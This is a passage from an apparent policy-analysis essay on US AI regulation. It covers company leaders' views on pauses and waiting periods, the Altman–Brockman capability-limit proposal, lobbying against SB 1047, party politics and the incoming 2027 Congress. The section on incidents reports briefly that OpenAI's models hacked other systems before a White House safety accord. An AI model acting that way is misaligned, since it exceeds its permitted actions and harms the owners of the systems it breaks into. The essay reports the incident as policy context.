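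This helps explain why companies that oppose many regulations might still ask for a general slowdown, and it fits Carlsmith's stag hunt, in which restraint makes sense only if others join in. It also gives some support to Sacks, since a law that slows everyone could help the leaders stay ahead. But Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum and let states go further in most areas, while a company looking for protection would probably prefer one weak law that overrides the states. Anthropic's record is mixed, though, because a draft bill it circulated in Congress would have overridden some state laws. The company promised to rewrite that part after Politico published the draft in October.

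Most company leaders did not endorse a general pause. Amodei calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable for three reasons. He worries that authoritarian states might build it first, which is a concern about power. He also points to the great benefits that would be lost, which are part of the containment cost. Finally, he believes that careful developers can make the risks very small, which is a claim about the danger itself. He says that Anthropic would stop if he changed his mind about how small the risks can be made.

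In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) argues that governments should act now instead of waiting for another warning. Someone who thinks nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe has good reason to agree, because a few more weeks between models wouldn't solve that problem. Amodei also has a financial reason to prefer a waiting period to a long pause. Anthropic listed its shares in November, and a long pause would cost its investors far more than a six-week delay.

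On 30 November, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed something between a waiting period and a ban. AI companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and could pass each limit only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Like the employees' request for tools, their proposal keeps a long halt possible without requiring anyone to accept the losses from one yet.

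### Incidents, lobbying and party politics

Growing belief in the danger explains the timing of the accord better than cost does. An outside audit was no more expensive before OpenAI's models hacked other systems, but the White House and the companies agreed on the accord only afterwards. Basu describes it as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. Companies had already made voluntary safety promises at the Seoul summit in 2024, so the incidents seem to have added auditors and deadlines but no legal force. This would be expected if belief in the danger had grown while resistance to binding rules had stayed the same.

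Lobbying is harder to separate from cost, because companies lobby against rules that would cost them money. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047. A company can win this way without misleading anyone, by making sure that politicians hear more about its costs than about the public's willingness to accept slower AI. Policy may therefore depend on the cost to well-organised groups, whatever the total cost to society. The Reagan administration's wish to put European chemical companies under the same rules as American ones also fits this explanation.

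Party politics can't explain Newsom's decisions, since he and Wiener are both Democrats and Democrats controlled the legislature that passed both bills. It matters more in Washington, where Parthasarathy thinks Trump's support for AI leaders left other Republicans no room to act. But Duball reports that Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, explained the lack of legislation differently, saying that progress in AI had made an earlier congressional report obsolete and that agreement was still hard to reach.

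The number of people who have to agree may matter as much as the cost. Officials issued the order against Fable in an afternoon, and the president needed only six companies' signatures for the accord. The administration also issued the January 2026 chip rules. Amodei's plan and the American bans need Congress, where many more people can block them. This would explain why the federal government adopted both a very low-cost measure and, briefly, a very high-cost one, but not the proposals in between.

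Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which will help distinguish between these explanations. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, expects them to try to regulate AI and Trump to veto whatever they pass. They would need two-thirds of both houses to override him. Parthasarathy is more hopeful that Republicans, having seen the consequences of doing nothing, will cooperate. If Democrats settle for disclosure rules like California's, cost will look more important than party. A veto of stricter rules would be harder to interpret, because Trump both objects to the burden on AI companies and has partisan reasons to deny Democrats a victory.
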